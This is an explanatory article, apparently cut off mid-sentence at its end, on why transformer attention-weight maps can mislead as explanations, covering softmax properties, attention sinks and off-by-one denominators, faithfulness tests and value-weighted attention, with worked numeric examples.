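# Why attention weight visualisations can mislead: softmax, value-weighted attention and comparing heads across sentences

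## What an attention map shows and what people conclude from it

Almost all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer breaks a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each position. Each layer revises these vectors, and a language model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position. Information passes between positions through attention heads, small units that work side by side within a layer. An attention map is a table of the weights one head used to pass information between positions in one text. It has a row for each position that receives information and a column for each position that may supply it, and each weight is between zero and one. Software usually draws the table as a grid of lighter and darker squares, or as lines of varying thickness between words.

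People treated these maps as explanations from the start. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, suggested that attention "could yield more interpretable models" and included an appendix with maps, one of which shows many heads linking the verb "making" to the distant words "more difficult". *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) examined the maps of BERT, an early transformer that reads a sentence in both directions. It called attention "naturally interpretable" because a weight has a clear meaning, which is how much one word counts when the head computes the next vector for another. This meaning covers only a single step inside a single head. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether the weights also explain what a model predicts, and *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues,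 2022) reviews the debate.

### From tokens to weights to a vector

The natural next word in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Sentences of this form are used in a common test called indirect object identification. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small, a language model small enough to study in detail, gets about 80% of them right. The example here is one attention head at the final "to", the position from which the model must predict the name.

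The head starts from the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. Write $x_i$ for that vector at position $i$, after a rescaling step that most models apply first. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V$$

These are the query, the key and the value. The query at the final "to" meets the key at each position $j$, and their dot product gives the attention score:

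$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of coordinates in a key. Vaswani and colleagues explain that without dividing by the square root, the dot products of long vectors tend to grow large, which makes training worse. If $d_k$ is 4, the query (2, 0, 1, 1) and the key (2, 1, 1, 1) have a dot product of 6 and a score of $6/\sqrt{4} = 3$.

Softmax then turns the scores of one query into attention weights. It raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total:

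$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{n \le i} \exp(s_{in})}$$

The sum runs only over positions up to $i$, because a model that predicts the next word may not look ahead (in BERT it runs over the whole text). The weights $\alpha_{i1}, \alpha_{i2}, \dots$ form one row of the attention map. They are all positive and add up to one, so no weight can rise unless another falls. Plotting programs show only these weights, which are computed before the head moves any information between positions.

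To move something, the head adds up the values in proportion to the weights and multiplies the result by a fourth matrix, $W_O$. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, write this in a form that keeps the attended positions apart:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, \tilde v_j, \qquad \tilde v_j = x_j W_V W_O$$

The projected value vector $\tilde v_j$ is what the head would add at the receiving position $i$ if it gave position $j$ a weight of one. The layer sums the outputs of all its heads and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$.

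The full calculation below uses invented numbers. Only four tokens have scores high enough to matter, and the projected value vectors have two coordinates, while real ones have hundreds. Suppose the first coordinate pushes the prediction towards "Mary" and the second towards "John".

| Attended token | Score | Exponential | Weight | Projected value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When | 2 | 7.39 | 0.24 | (0.1, 0.1) |
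| John (first) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.09 | (0, 2) |
| Mary | 3 | 20.09 | 0.64 | (2, 0) |
| John (second) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.03 | (0, 2) |

The head adds (1.31, 0.26) to the residual stream at the final "to", which favours "Mary". The map shows only the table's weight column.

### Where a head attends and what it moves

Of the four matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect only the scores, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ affect only the projected value vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis of very small transformers on this division. The query-key circuit determines which positions a head draws on, and the output-value circuit determines what an attended token does to the output. The paper illustrates the separation with a thought experiment in which the model is run twice. The first run is used only to record the attention weights, and the second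 holds them fixed at the recorded values. In a model with only attention layers, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens.

The split between the query-key and output-value circuits can cause errors. In a model with a single attention layer, Elhage and colleagues describe a head that attends back to "keep" and helps complete both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". The query-key circuit matches "keep" with both "in" and "at". The output-value circuit has access only to "keep", so it raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay" whether the current word is "in" or "at". As a result, the head also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. An attention map of this head would show a sensible link between "in" and "keep" but would not show the mistake.

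Replacing the projected value vector of "Mary" in the table with (0, 0) leaves the row of the map unchanged, with "Mary" still darkest at 0.64, but nothing from "Mary" then reaches the final position. Within one head on one pass, the weights contain no information about $W_V$ or $W_O$. In deeper models the two circuits do influence each other across layers, since one head's output can enter the queries and keys of a later head.

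### Four claims people draw from a map

Suppose that a real head in GPT-2 small produces a row like the invented one, and that the model goes on to predict "Mary". Someone who looks at the map might conclude any of these, in rising order of strength:

1. The weight claim: at this position in this sentence, the head put most of its weight on "Mary".
2. The movement claim: the head moved information from "Mary" to the final position.
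3. The effect claim: that information changed the prediction.
4. The role claim: this head does this job in general, on sentences of this kind.

In conversation they slide into one another. "The model looked at Mary" can mean any of the four.

The map is sufficient evidence for a claim about the weights, provided the claim specifies the head, layer and row. Choosing which map to show can mislead, though, because there are so many. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so one sentence yields 144 maps. With 14 tokens (counting the comma), each map has 105 cells that can be filled, for a total of more than 15,000 weights. Someone who searches that many for a dark square at "Mary" has a good chance of finding one, whether or not it matters.

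The movement claim also depends on the values, specifically on the length of the weighted vector $\alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j$ and its direction relative to everything else the head adds. For example, *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) traces how a language model rebuilds a word that the tokenizer has split into fragments. It uses patching, which means copying internal quantities from one run into another to see how much of the difference between the runs they account for. Patching three heads in an early layer together closed 39% of the gap between the runs. Nearly all of the effect came through the value vectors at one position. Patching the queries, the keys or the attention patterns changed almost nothing, so comparing the attention maps of the two runs would not have revealed the effect.

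A head may move a lot of information without changing the prediction. According to *Warranted Attention* (2026), a weight gives the proportion read from an item, not how strongly the information supports a particular prediction. Weights also have no sign, so they don't show whether a head makes a prediction more or less likely. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which worked out how GPT-2 small handles the sentence about John and Mary, found "name mover" heads that output the remaining name and other heads that write in the opposite direction, making the model less confident of it. A claim about a head's effect therefore requires running the model again with something changed.

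In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) ran such a test on attention as a whole. They added a bonus to the score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark, in all heads and layers at once, which raised the average attention on these tokens by 16–24%. Retrieval from context did not improve in GPT-2 or in a LLaMA model with about a billion parameters. The study is a small preprint with only two random seeds for each LLaMA model. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the shift in attention only for tokens five places back, while the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. Because they changed all heads and layers together, the test also cannot settle whether a particular weight in a particular head matters. The result is still evidence against assuming that more attention on a token means more influence.

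The role claim needs evidence from many sentences, and the best-known results of map-based research are of this kind. For each word, Clark and colleagues took the other word to which a BERT head gave the most weight as that head's prediction. They scored the predictions against a hand-annotated collection of newspaper text. Head 8-10 (layer 8, head 10) linked direct objects to their verbs 86.8% of the time, against 40.0% for the best rule that always picks a word at a fixed distance. This is solid evidence of where the head attends for direct objects, which is the weight claim repeated over a whole corpus. However, counting high weights can't show whether BERT uses the head to handle direct objects. The scoring also leaves out BERT's two special markers, [CLS] at the start of the text and [SEP] at the end of each segment, although words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP] in this head.

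Removing a head to see how much the model's performance drops can also mislead. *Interpretability in the Wild* describes "backup" heads in GPT-2 small that do not normally move the name to the output but start doing so when researchers disable the regular name movers. A small drop after removal therefore does not prove that the head contributed nothing.

This ordering resembles the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which runs from association through intervention to counterfactuals. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies the ladder to interpretability research and assigns each rung its own type of evidence. The four claims fit the ladder only loosely. The weight and movement claims follow from one recorded run, and the effect claim belongs on the intervention rung. The role claim also requires generality, which is separate from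 causation.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Attention maps appeal to people largely because they match what a human reader would have attended to. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. A map's match with human attention tends to blur the two. They give the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction about reoffending along with an explanation. A persuasive but wrong explanation may be worse than none.

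They also argue that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. Better results for users don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. A system could highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust it and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would not explain how it reached its answers.

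DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, tested whether word scores match human annotations and whether they reflect what the model used. On film reviews, they compared a classifier's attention weights with the word scores of LIME, a method that perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the results. Attention agreed better with the passages that human annotators had marked (0.417 against 0.280, on a scale where 1 is perfect). However, deleting LIME's highest-ranked words weakened the prediction more than deleting attention's (0.187 against 0.129). Deleting random words weakened it by only 0.058, so the attention weights did carry some information about what the model used. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, deleting the words with the most attention had barely more effect than deleting random ones (0.037 against 0.034), and LIME also matched the annotators better.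 These classifiers had one attention layer on top of BERT, so the figures do not apply directly to a head deep inside a transformer.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation of a complex model will be faithful on every input, because explanations are approximations that leave things out. They want researchers to ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

### Ablation and the two removal tests

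Ablation means removing or replacing part of a model's computation to see how its output changes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews ways to ablate attention heads. Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a dataset, so later layers are less likely to receive vectors unlike those they normally handle. A third approach trains an on/off switch for each head, with a penalty for keeping heads on, and the heads that stay on are the ones the model needs.

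Two removal tests apply the same idea to a ranking of tokens, such as the ranking by attention weight. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its own prediction on the full text $x$, and let $r$ be the set of tokens that the explanation ranks highest. DeYoung and colleagues define

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text with those tokens taken out. For comprehensiveness one removes what the explanation calls important, and a large drop is a good sign. For sufficiency one keeps only that, and here a good explanation has a drop near zero. If a model gives its prediction a probability of 0.90, falls to 0.30 without the highlighted words and reaches 0.85 on those words alone, comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency 0.05. Because the result depends on how many tokens one removes, DeYoung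 and colleagues average over several cuts, from the top 1% of tokens to the top 50%.

The tests can also be run inside a model. Cunningham and Muça Cirone leave the text intact and set the projected value vectors of the chosen tokens to zero in every layer, then measure how much worse the model predicts the text. They do this to the highest-ranked tokens to test comprehensiveness and to the lowest-ranked to test sufficiency. This is closer to what an attention map represents, because it can remove a token's influence through the heads while leaving the token in the sentence.

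Both tests assume that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg state without endorsing. If either of two words would be enough for the prediction, deleting one changes little, and both look unimportant. A text with words removed may also be unlike anything the model met in training, and then a drop could reflect the damage to the text more than the loss of the word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this second problem in its definition of faithfulness, which requires that an explanation's scores predict the effects of a stated set of interventions to within a stated tolerance, and that training has prepared the model for the altered states those interventions produce. Few language models in ordinary use have been trained this way, so a removal score for one of them mixes the importance of a token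 with the model's reaction to an unfamiliar input.

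## How softmax ties the weights in a row together

Softmax keeps the differences between the scores in a row, discards their overall level and makes every weight depend on every score. A single weight is therefore a poor measure of how well one word matched the query. Without removal tests, which require further runs of the model, one recorded row of an attention map supports only some conclusions about how its tokens compare with one another.

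### From scores to weights and back

Take one row, so that the query is fixed, and write $s_j$ for the score of position $j$ and $\alpha_j$ for its weight. Adding the same number $c$ to every score multiplies every exponential by $e^c$, and the factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{s_j + c}}{\sum_n e^{s_n + c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{s_j}}{e^c \sum_n e^{s_n}} = \alpha_j$$

Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and so do scores of 102, 101 and 100 or −3, −4 and −5. In the last case the query has a negative dot product with every key, but the map looks the same. A weight of 0.665 may therefore belong to an excellent match or to the least bad of several poor ones.

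The difference between two scores does survive. Dividing one weight by another removes the denominator they share:

$$\frac{\alpha_j}{\alpha_k} = e^{s_j - s_k}$$

When one score in a row is one point higher than another, its weight is 2.72 times as large, and when it is two points higher, its weight is 7.39 times as large, whatever else is in the row. Since $s_j - s_k = \ln(\alpha_j/\alpha_k)$, someone who has the numerical weights in a row can recover its scores, up to one unknown constant added to all of them.

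Large differences in score can be invisible on an attention map. Weights of 0.001 and 0.00001 both look white, but the scores behind them are 4.6 points apart. In the invented example of a head applied to the sentence beginning "When John and Mary went to the store", the highest-scoring token, "Mary", is only 3 points above the lowest, the second "John".

### How one score changes every weight

Differentiating the softmax formula shows what happens when a single score moves:

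$$\frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial s_j} = \alpha_j (1 - \alpha_j), \qquad \frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial s_k} = -\alpha_j \alpha_k \quad (k \neq j)$$

Softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials in the row, so raising one score lowers every other weight. With weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, raising the lowest score by 0.01 adds about 0.0008 to its own weight. About 0.0006 of this comes from the largest weight and 0.0002 from the middle one. Both shrink by the same proportion, about 0.09%.

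The expression on the left is largest when a weight is one half and almost zero when the weight is near zero or one. It is therefore hard to judge the size of a lead from a very dark square. With only two scores in the row, a lead of 5 points gives a weight of 0.993 and a lead of 10 gives 0.99995.

The table shows the effect of a strong competitor in the example sentence. It gives the row first without "Mary" and then with it, with all scores held fixed.

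| Attended token | Score | Weight without "Mary" | Weight with "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | 2 | 0.665 | 0.237 |
| John (first) | 1 | 0.245 | 0.087 |
| John (second) | 0 | 0.090 | 0.032 |
| Mary | 3 | none | 0.644 |

The weight of "When" drops by almost two thirds although its score has not changed. The ratio of its weight to that of the first "John" is 2.72 in both columns. In general, a new token with weight $w$ multiplies every other weight by $1 - w$, which is 0.356 here.

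A fall in a token's weight therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its key matches the query less well. If the score of "When" rose from 2 to 2.5 as "Mary" joined the row, the weight of "When" would still drop from 0.665 to 0.339 because of the added score for "Mary". The drop still matters, because the head now adds less of the projected value vector of "When" to the receiving position.

A simple check is to compare the token's weight with the weights of others in the same row. If the ratios hold steady while its weight falls, a competing token caused the drop. Unlike in the table, inserting a word in a real sentence also changes the vectors used to compute later queries and keys, so the scores change too. Longer sentences also have more competing tokens, which makes weights harder to compare between sentences.

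### Why a standard head cannot attend to nothing

The weights in a row must add up to one, so a standard head cannot give every token zero weight. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) compares this fixed total to a budget that a head has to spend even when no token is useful.

Richter and Wattenhofer (2020) describe the same constraint geometrically in *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage*. A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, so it always lies inside their convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. They prove that no such average can represent "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, although several heads and layers together can.

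In the example, the projected value vectors are (0.1, 0.1) for "When", (0, 2) for each "John" and (2, 0) for "Mary". The head's output must lie inside the triangle with these corners, and (0, 0) is outside it. The closest the head can get to adding nothing is about (0.1, 0.1), and for that almost all the weight must be on "When". The map would then show one very dark square even though the head is adding as little as it can. A head whose value vectors point in opposing directions can also add little by weighting them so that they cancel.

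Trained models do behave like this. Voita and colleagues (2018) found a translation model that generally attended to the end-of-sentence symbol to ignore the previous sentence. Many language models put such weight on the first token, which is the best-known attention sink.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) isolates the effect of the fixed total using a one-layer, one-head model and a task built around a trigger token. At every position except the trigger, the softmax head put nearly all its weight on the first token, with negligible variation over 1,000 test examples. An otherwise identical model that replaced softmax with another function reached comparable accuracy with weights near zero at those positions.

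### Rectified attention

The replacement in that experiment was ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Zhang, Titov and Sennrich (2021), in *Sparse Attention with Linear Units*, had already built translation models on it, under the name rectified linear attention (ReLA). The weight is simply

$$\alpha_j = \max(0, s_j)$$

None of the three softmax properties holds when ReLU replaces softmax. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 2, 1 and 0, and these stay the same when a token with a score of 3 joins the row. Subtracting 5 from every score makes every weight zero, which Zhang and colleagues call null attention. A zero weight means that nothing from that position passes through the head, whereas softmax never gives an exact zero to a token the head is allowed to see.

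Earlier sparse replacements for softmax, such as sparsemax and entmax, can assign individual tokens a weight of exactly zero. Each row must still add up to one, so they can assign zero weight to most of a sentence but not all of it.

The change reduced translation quality only slightly. From English to German, ReLA scored 26.6 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 26.9 for softmax and 26.7 for entmax. The model did not train with ReLU alone, so Zhang and colleagues added a step that rescales the combined output of a layer's heads. As a result, the size of a ReLA weight has no fixed unit, although a weight of zero has a fixed meaning.

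Some heads were inactive most of the time. In one layer that links the German output to the English source, one head had a null row for 83% of German tokens and tended to become active after a verb. Another had a null row for 95% of tokens, but almost never directly after a comma, where it attended to the relevant English clause. Under softmax, the null rows would have summed to one like any others, so a reader could not easily have told them from the active rows.

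Null rows also carried information about the input. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the German sentences so that they no longer matched the English ones, the share of null rows rose clearly. They then ranked the training data by this share and checked 100 sentence pairs from each end by hand. About 95% of the pairs with few null rows were correct translations, compared with about 1% of those with many. These were small translation models, with about 72 million parameters. The recent open models described next kept softmax but changed its denominator.

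### An extra term in the denominator

The cheaper way to let a head attend to nothing is to add a term to the denominator that belongs to no token:

$$\tilde\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{b} + \sum_n e^{s_n}}$$

According to *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026), Miller proposed a version with a constant term in 2023, called "off-by-one" attention. This is the case $b = 0$, which adds exactly 1. In the version that recent models use, each head learns its own $b$ during training. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) describes the term as a virtual key that absorbs weight and contributes no value.

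At least three families of open models have the learned term. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that it lets a head give no attention to any token. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) and DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describe models with the same design. In DeepSeek-V4, a column of the map may stand for several tokens, because the model compresses groups of earlier tokens into shared entries and attends to those.

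The effect on a row is simple to state. Let $Z$ be the ordinary softmax denominator, $\sum_n e^{s_n}$. Then

$$\tilde\alpha_j = g\,\alpha_j, \qquad g = \frac{Z}{Z + e^{b}}$$

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves this equivalence. The factor $g$ lies between zero and one and is the same for the whole row, so it preserves the ratios between the tokens' weights but reduces their total from one to $g$. Standard softmax gives the same weights for scores of 2, 1 and 0 as for scores of −3, −4 and −5. With $g$ included and $b = 0$, the first row's weights are 0.610, 0.225 and 0.083, which add up to 0.917, while the second row's are 0.046, 0.017 and 0.006, which add up to 0.070.

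A common shift now matters because it changes the tokens' scores relative to $b$. As *Heads of Security* (2026) points out for gpt-oss, it would cancel again if $b$ moved by the same amount. Since $b$ is a stored parameter, anyone with the model's weights can recover the actual scores from a row:

$$s_j = b + \ln \frac{\tilde\alpha_j}{1 - \sum_n \tilde\alpha_n}$$

A plotting program that rescales such rows to add up to one would delete this information.

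Tokens still compete for weight when the extra term is included. Adding a token with a score of 3 to the row of 2, 1 and 0 cuts the first weight from 0.610 to 0.230. The warning about falling weights therefore applies to gpt-oss, MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4 as much as to GPT-2. *Affine-Scaled Attention* also objects that $b$ does not depend on the input, which limits how well a head can adapt the reduction to the context. The reduction varies from row to row, because $Z$ depends on the scores, but each head uses the same threshold for every text.

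Xiaomi added the term to improve performance and tested it in a 32-billion-parameter model in which some layers could attend only to the most recent 128 tokens. With so few tokens available, a head may often have nothing relevant to attend to. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model scored 54.9 without the term and 58.3 with it. A version in which every layer could attend to the whole text scored 57.3. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the term made no difference.

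Some heads still put heavy weight on the first token when they have the option to attend to nothing. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found this in the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model, particularly in the middle layers. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the Chinese company MiniMax tried the term that provides this option but left it out of its final design, partly because the first token kept its role in several heads. A dark square at the first token in gpt-oss therefore cannot be explained simply by the lack of an alternative.

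### Whether sharp peaks come from the task or from training

Many rows in real maps have one dark square and little else. The task may have required the head to single out that token, but training might also produce such peaks when the task does not need them. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) investigates this second possibility.

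They reduce a head to its last step, a set of value vectors averaged with softmax weights, and let training adjust the values and the scores freely. The loss depends only on the average. A row of equal weights could therefore do as well as a row with a single weight of one, given suitable values. Let $u_j$ measure how far the value vector of token $j$ points in the direction that lowers the loss, and let $\bar u = \sum_n \alpha_n u_n$ be its weighted average over the row. For a loss of the kind used to train classifiers and language models, training then changes the scores and the values at the rates

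$$\frac{ds_j}{dt} = \gamma\, \alpha_j (u_j - \bar u), \qquad \frac{du_j}{dt} = \gamma\, c\, \alpha_j$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $\gamma$ is a positive number that shrinks as the loss falls. The subtraction of $\bar u$ comes directly from the softmax derivative. A token whose value is more useful than average gains score and therefore weight. A larger weight makes its value improve faster, which raises its score again. Varre and colleagues prove that a token with a small initial advantage ends up with all the weight, even though a more even row could have served equally well.

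The result depends on the loss and on the function that turns scores into weights. With squared error, the push from training fades so quickly that the weights sharpen only partly. Varre and colleagues also replaced softmax with functions that treat each score separately, such as ReLU or the sigmoid (an S-shaped curve between zero and one). They did not see the same sharpening, because these functions do not lead to an average being subtracted.

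One experiment used a classification task in which every token gives away the answer, so any attention map would solve it. A model with one layer and one softmax head was easy to fool by changing one token, as expected if it relied on very few tokens. The effect gradually disappeared with more heads and layers, because different heads concentrated on different tokens. In this experiment, a peak in the attention map could correctly show which token the model depended on and still mislead readers about which tokens were informative, since all of them were.

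Varre and colleagues compared two full-size language models with 7 billion parameters each, one using softmax attention and the other sigmoid, matched in settings and computing power. Heads in the softmax model put a much larger share of their weight on their top token than heads in the sigmoid model did. This result agrees with the theory, but it comes from a single pair of models.

The sharpness of a row can also depend on training choices that barely affect the predictions. In *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026) trained one-layer models on artificial sentences in which only some tokens helped to predict the next one. All versions reached almost zero loss, but those with the usual separate matrices often put little weight on the informative tokens. When the query and key matrices learned faster than the value and output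 matrices, the weight moved to the informative tokens and accuracy stayed the same.

They traced this to how little the loss falls when attention becomes sharper. With attention held fixed, the value and output matrices could bring the loss close to zero with only 20% of the weight on informative tokens, and raising that share beyond 40% brought hardly any further gain. Experiments on question answering, hate speech and subject-verb agreement showed similar changes in attention, with largely unchanged performance. A diffuse row is therefore weak evidence that a model missed the relevant words.

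Neither result shows that any particular peak in a large model is an accident of training. The proof by Varre and colleagues assumes that the loss pushes the output in a fixed direction and that the scores can vary freely, whereas a real head computes its scores from the text. Some tasks also require a softmax head to concentrate its weight. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* proves that, on the trigger task, a softmax model can reach low loss only by concentrating its weight when processing positions where it has nothing to do.

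## Weighting attention by the size of the values

An attention map leaves out the value vectors, which differ in length from token to token. Value-weighted attention multiplies each weight by the length of the attended token's value vector. It requires only one recorded run of the model, so it takes less compute than any other way of getting evidence that a head moved information from one position to another.

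### Multiplying a weight by a length

Position $j$ supplies the vector $\alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j$ to the head's output. Because a softmax weight is always positive, the length of this vector is

$$\|\alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j\| = \alpha_{ij}\,\|\tilde v_j\|$$

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed analysing the product of each attention weight and the length of its projected value vector, instead of the weight alone. To calculate this product for one row, one records the head's weights and input vectors, then multiplies each vector by $W_V$ and $W_O$ to get the projected value vectors. Finally, one multiplies the length of each projected vector (the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates) by the weight in the same column.

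Suppose that a head attends to three tokens:

| Attended token | Weight | Length of projected value vector | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.15 | 2 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

B contributes the largest vector in this row, nearly four times as long as A's, and C contributes one more than half as long as A's. An attention map of the row would have one dark square, at A, and C would be almost white.

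Trained models often combine a large weight with a short value vector. Elhage and colleagues explain that when no token matches what a head responds to, the head sometimes uses a particular token with a small value vector as a resting position. Their main example is the induction head, which attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability that the same token comes next. When the current token has not occurred before, the induction heads in their two-layer model attend to the first token and do nothing. A map of the raw attention weights for such a head has a dark first column, which fades once the weights are multiplied by the lengths of the value vectors.

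The multiplication has a simple meaning in terms of attention scores. Since $\|\tilde v_j\| = e^{\ln\|\tilde v_j\|}$, the product is

$$\alpha_{ij}\,\|\tilde v_j\| = \frac{e^{\,s_{ij} + \ln\|\tilde v_j\|}}{\sum_n e^{\,s_{in}}}$$

Weighting by length therefore orders the tokens the same way as adding the logarithm of each vector's length to its token's score. In the example, A's score is 1.67 points higher than B's. But A's vector is 20 times shorter, which lowers A by 3.00 points relative to B, so B ends up about 1.3 points higher. Two tokens swap places only when the one with the lower score has the longer vector and the difference in log length is greater than the difference in score.

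In the invented row for "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correction does not change the main conclusion. "Mary" still ranks first, with a weight of 0.64 and a vector of length 2, which gives 1.29. "When" has the second-largest weight, 0.24, but its vector has a length of only 0.14, so the product is 0.03. This moves it from second place to last, behind both occurrences of "John".

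### What the total of a row means

The products in a row do not add up to one. In the three-token example they add up to 0.43, and this total limits the size of the head's output. By the triangle inequality, a sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths:

$$\|o_i\| \le \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\|\tilde v_j\|$$

The output may be much shorter than 0.43 if the vectors point in opposing directions, which lengths alone cannot reveal.

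*One Token Is Enough* (2026) applies the same inequality to whole layers of diffusion language models, which generate text by refining many positions over several steps. If most of the weight in each head is on tokens with very short value vectors, the layer leaves the residual stream vector at the receiving position nearly unchanged.

This argument also requires the remaining weight to be small. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.95 on a token whose vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.05 on a token whose vector has length 2. Multiplying each weight by the vector's length gives 0.095 and 0.10. The head's output is small compared with what it could have added, but the second token contributes slightly more than half of the total with a twentieth of the weight.

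Rescaling the products so that each row adds up to one would discard the total. The three tokens would then have shares of 19%, 70% and 12%, and they would have the same shares if every vector were a hundred times shorter. Colour scales can cause the same problem. Kobayashi and colleagues set the darkest colour in some of their figures to the largest value in that figure. This is reasonable for finding patterns within one figure, but equally dark squares in different figures can stand for very different lengths. A value-weighted map is much more useful with its numerical scale printed beside it.

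### Why other corrections leave out the length

Gradients are a common alternative to attention weights. A gradient measures how much an output would change after a tiny change in an input. Kobayashi and colleagues argue that gradients, like attention weights alone, ignore the size of the input. They illustrate this with a simple sum, $b = \sum_j k_j a_j$. The gradient of $b$ with respect to $a_j$ is $k_j$, however large or small $a_j$ is. If $k_j$ is 0.8 and $a_j$ is 0.1, the gradient is 0.8 although the term contributes only 0.08. They acknowledge that real attention is not linear in this way, so the comparison is an analogy.

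They also compare their method with "effective attention", a correction by Brunner and colleagues from the same year. Effective attention subtracts any part of the weights that has no effect on the head's output because the value vectors cancel it out. In a short text there is usually nothing to subtract, so the corrected weights are the same as the raw ones. The three-token example would therefore normally keep its weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, because A's vector is short but not zero. Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector works for texts of any size.

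### Before or after the output matrix

Value-weighted attention has two definitions, which can give different maps of the same head. Elhage and colleagues multiply the attention weight by the length of the value vector, $\|v_j\| = \|x_j W_V\|$. Kobayashi and colleagues multiply it by the length of the value vector after projection by the output matrix, $\|\tilde v_j\| = \|x_j W_V W_O\|$. Elhage and colleagues say their version shows "how big a vector is moved from each position" and credit Kobayashi and colleagues with introducing the approach, but they do not discuss the difference between the two definitions.

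The difference matters because a model's behaviour does not determine the length of a value vector. In the formula that Elhage and colleagues give for a head, the value and output matrices appear only as a product. Take any positive number $c$, multiply every entry of $W_V$ by $c$ and divide every entry of $W_O$ by $c$:

$$v_j' = x_j\,(c\,W_V) = c\,v_j, \qquad \tilde v_j' = x_j\,(c\,W_V)\left(\tfrac{1}{c}W_O\right) = \tilde v_j$$

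The attention weights and the projected value vectors stay the same, so the head adds what it added before and the model makes the same predictions. But the value vectors are now $c$ times as long. With $c = 10$, a map drawn by the first definition would make this head look ten times as active, while a map drawn by the second would not change.

The value vectors of two heads may therefore differ in length only because training split a scale factor differently between the value and output matrices. The length after the output matrix is the only one of the two definitions that is safe for comparing heads.

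Multiplying all of a head's value vectors by a single number leaves the order of its tokens unchanged, but a more general change can reverse it. For any invertible matrix $M$, replacing $W_V$ with $W_V M$ and $W_O$ with $M^{-1}W_O$ doesn't change the model's output. Suppose two tokens have equal weights and value vectors of (2, 0) and (0, 1), and $W_O$ leaves vectors as they are. The first value vector is twice as long as the second. Let $M$ divide the first coordinate by 4 and multiply the second by 4. The value vectors become (0.5, 0) and (0, 4), so the second token appears to supply eight times as much as the first. The new output matrix undoes the change, so the projected value vectors are still (2, 0) and (0, 1).

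Training does not pick $M$ at random, and in many heads the two definitions probably rank the tokens similarly. The first definition is also adequate for what Elhage and colleagues wanted to do, which was to fade out resting positions in individual heads of a small model. The second is still the better default, especially in models where several heads share one set of value vectors to save memory. The first definition gives all those heads the same lengths even though each has its own part of the output matrix.

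The second definition also costs little extra to compute. Projected value vectors are long (768 coordinates in BERT-base, against 64 for a value vector), but their lengths can be found without writing them out:

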